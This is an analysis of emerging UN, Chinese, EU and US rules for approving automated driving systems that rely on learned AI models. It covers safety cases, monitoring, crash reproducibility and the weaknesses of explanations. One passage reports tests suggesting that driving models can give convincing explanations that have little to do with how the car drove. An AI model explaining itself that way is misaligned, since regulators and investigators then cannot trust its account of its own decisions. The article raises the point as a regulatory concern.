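In March a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This gives manufacturers freedom in how they prove safety and gives the people who judge the proof a lot of responsibility. Mutual recognition adds to that responsibility because a car approved by a lenient authority can be sold in every country that applies the regulation.

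Those assessors don't have complete instructions yet. According to a British paper from September, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, some requirements in Regulation 185 have no specific provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. A guidance document is due for adoption in March 2027, about two months after the earliest date the regulation can take effect. A workshop on putting the rules into practice first met in October.

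The United Kingdom has also considered whether authorities could approve an automated driving system separately from the car. This would help a software supplier that sells to several carmakers avoid repeated assessments. But according to the British paper on the idea, suppliers might withhold information and legal responsibility could become unclear. The supplier of a driving model may not know that the carmaker will later add a voice assistant to the same computer.

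The European Commission presented tests of two warning signs for in-service monitoring, using recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that, given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, the measure rates the crash as more dangerous 88% of the time. These measures are useful for spotting tailgating, but neither gives much warning of a pedestrian still hidden between parked vehicles.

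Calculating crash and near-miss rates also requires knowing how far the vehicles were driven. ITF recommends that authorities collect the distance driven and the type of environment along with incident data, which would fill this gap in US crash reports.

### The competent and careful driver

Manufacturers have some choice in how to apply the concept of a "competent and careful human driver". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises a British proposal under which each manufacturer would explain how it has determined and applied the concept. The manufacturer could compare its car with a model of a reference driver, or define how a careful driver behaves.

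The choice matters when a pedestrian appears 20 metres ahead. If the reference driver is travelling at 50 km/h and takes one second to react, they cover 13.9 metres before braking and hit the pedestrian at about 35 km/h. A car that hit the pedestrian at 30 km/h would therefore perform better than the reference driver.

A rule about behaviour might instead start from the fact that a careful driver slows down beside a row of parked vehicles before anyone appears. At 30 km/h, the same driver would stop in less than 13 metres. This approach is better for this street because it includes the choice of speed, but the manufacturer must write down what careful driving means in many situations. That brings back part of the specification problem that learning from data was supposed to avoid.

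### The UN's unfinished work on AI

Regulation 185 and GTR 26 are technology-neutral, as Siddartha Khastgir notes in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). A manufacturer has to demonstrate the same level of safety whether its planner consists of hand-written rules or one large network. The draft GTR included a statement on the use of AI, and carmakers' and suppliers' associations submitted a clarification of it in December 2025, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025).

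A separate working group is doing more detailed work on AI. The forum set it up in 2025, a year after adopting general considerations under which software updates involving AI should not significantly change certified functions without renewed certification. By April 2026 the group's catalogue contained 23 risks, including black-box behaviour, poisoned data, distribution shift and insufficient test coverage. For each risk, the catalogue lists standards and frameworks that address it, such as ISO/PAS 8800.

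The group's members disagree on what belongs in its reference document. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Canada proposed describing bias as a systematic disparity in performance, while two industry associations wanted to drop a paragraph on such disparities in favour of a neighbouring one. France supported keeping the mention of the risks of adversarial inputs and unreliable estimates of uncertainty. US carmakers asked for neutral statements of fact that would not pre-empt regulation.

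SMIRK's results are a good reason to include performance disparities in the safety case, because the system did much worse on the construction worker than its overall miss rate indicated.

The group did not finish by June 2026, so the forum extended the group's mandate by a year, and the formal document is due in June 2027. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) describes a July plan to move the risk-by-risk table of safety practices to an annex and discuss common themes in the main text. This may make the document easier to read, but the table would be more useful to an inspector assessing a particular model.

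The document also cannot replace rules on how to inspect a model. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group* reports that when the forum revised the group's mandate in March, Sweden supported the change but pointed out that approval authorities would eventually need to know how to assess AI.

### Japan's questions about end-to-end systems

On 2 October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN group responsible for the automated driving rules examine end-to-end systems specifically. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the proposal as three steps: identify the issues, discuss them and possible requirements for the systems, and then consider amendments. Japan sees benefits in end-to-end systems, which respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy because they depend less on detailed maps. But it is concerned that people can see little of how these systems reach a decision, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce,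 and that investigators may not find the cause of an accident.

Suppose a car hits a pedestrian carrying an umbrella. If the car's software is modular, investigators could check whether the detector had reported a person and, if it had, examine the planner. An end-to-end model may provide only the camera images and the trajectory, although some also produce intermediate results that people can read.

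To reproduce the decision, investigators need the exact weights and inputs that the model used, along with any random numbers. Some vision-language-action models turn random noise into a trajectory, so the same images can lead to different plans. Twenty seconds of uncompressed video from eight cameras takes up about 29 GB. If the car stores a compressed copy instead, the model may detect a pedestrian in the replay whom it missed on the road.

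With a faithful replay, investigators can experiment, for example by removing the umbrella from the images and running the model again. If the car then brakes, the umbrella probably contributed to the crash, even if nobody can identify the weights responsible. Reproducibility is therefore the most practical of Japan's concerns to regulate, because a manufacturer can achieve it without making its model interpretable.

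### China, the European Union and the United States

The major markets differ in how much they require before a car goes on the road.

| Rules | Legal force | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Binding in countries that apply it | Expected at the end of January 2027 |
| GTR 26 | Basis for national rules | Adopted June 2026, with no automatic effect on national law |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Mandatory national standard | New vehicle types from July 2027, all types from July 2028 |
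| EU AI Act | Indirect, through vehicle approval rules | When the EU writes or amends those rules |
| US federal guidance | Voluntary | Public comments until July 2027 |

China's representative told a UN working party in January that China had based its standard on the draft GTR but added more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The standard covers Level 3 and 4 systems. If a person fails to take over from a Level 3 system, the car must be able to change lanes and should try to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The car must switch on its hazard lights, and the system must stay off until the powertrain is restarted (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

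Detailed rules like these are easy to test on a track, whatever software the car uses. But they rest on assumptions, such as that moving to the roadside is safer than blocking a lane. That is usually true, but it was not in San Francisco in October 2023, when a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. The robotaxi wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about six metres. A safety case therefore has to include evidence that the car can detect when it must not move.

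The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI that serves as a safety component of a vehicle as high-risk but leaves most of the regulation to vehicle law. A carmaker therefore doesn't have to follow the Act's high-risk procedures directly for its driving model. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules under the vehicle approval laws. These requirements cover risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The human oversight requirement will need some interpretation for driverless cars.

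The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has entered into force according to a headline in ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Omnibus was to delay many duties for high-risk AI and make real-world testing easier for products such as cars, while leaving cars under their own approval laws. One of these laws, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), already covers fully automated vehicles. Inside Global Tech expected the EU to add Regulation 185 to its approval system soon after the UN vote.

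When the UN forum voted on GTR 26, the United States supported it but had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving. Members of the 1998 agreement are expected to start a national process for adopting some or all of a new GTR. If a country concludes that it can't adopt the rules, it tells the forum why, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains. The vote therefore commits the US government to consider the rules but not to adopt them.

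On 31 July NHTSA opened a docket for comments on new voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs lists possible chapters on safety cases, safety management, advanced testing methods, remote assistance and monitoring after deployment. NHTSA plans to publish drafts one topic at a time and combine them later. Good guidance would help careful companies, but a company with a weak safety case could ignore it until a crash or a defect investigation exposed the problem.

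### Approving a model that nobody can read

Supporters of technology-neutral rules compare approval to a driving test, in which the examiner checks whether a learner drives safely and doesn't need to know how the learner's brain recognises a pedestrian. But the examiner can also rely on what people have in common. Someone who stops for one pedestrian will almost certainly recognise another who carries an umbrella, while a trained network may not. ITF similarly describes AI's decision-making as fundamentally different from a human's.

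A better argument for neutrality is that rules about a particular design go out of date. Salay and colleagues advised in 2017 that machine learning be kept inside individual components. A law requiring this would have banned end-to-end driving before anyone knew how well it could work. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), whose members run state licensing agencies, also preferred performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones in its comments on the draft GTR (AAMVA, 2026).

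Requiring explanations from a model could also backfire. ITF recommends that AI systems be able to explain how specific inputs led to specific decisions, so that known risks don't return. Accurate explanations would be valuable, but the *ReasonBreak* tests of NVIDIA's Alpamayo models suggest that a regulator that demanded explanations might get convincing text that had little to do with how the car drove.

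The main argument for AI-specific requirements is that evidence about outcomes arrives late. A new company has no driving record like Waymo's, and even Waymo's record is weaker evidence about a model released last week. Before launch, the authority has to rely mainly on audits and on a safety case written by the company that wants approval.

Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who led the writing of UL 4600, has catalogued ways safety cases go wrong. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) warns against discounting failures. Suppose a car fails in three of 30,000 encounters, and its developers dismiss all three because they have since retrained the model. They might then claim that it had no failures and, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below one in 10,000. With the three failures included, the 95% upper limit is about 2.6 in 10,000. The retrained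 model still needs evidence of its own.

They also warn that recordings of human driving leave out situations that people avoid. Careful drivers slow down near a school bus, so the data contains few examples of a car passing one at full speed with children about to cross. A learned model might get into that situation with no relevant examples to draw on. Neither a very large data set nor a long list of successful tests would reveal the gap.

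An example from aviation shows the harm a weak safety case can do. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the aircraft's recently completed safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who wrote it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. They had left about 40% of the identified hazards open. Independent assessment, as in UL 4600, is one remedy if the assessor looks for reasons why a claim might be false rather than only checking that each claim has a supporting document.

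Regulators could address the weaknesses of learned software without prescribing how to build it. They could require detection results for each group of pedestrians, running times measured while every other program in the car is active, a comparison of each new version with the last, and a faithful replay of any serious crash. These requirements would apply to any driving system, so they would fit the terms of reference for the next phase of UN work, which call for proposals that are "performance based and technology neutral".

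An authority could reasonably approve a model it can't interpret if it had that evidence, including some from tests the manufacturer doesn't control, and if the car had an independent checker. Good procedures and promising forecasts alone would not be enough. The UN group responsible for the next amendments holds its first meeting in The Hague from 7 December, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group expects intermediate drafts by January 2028.
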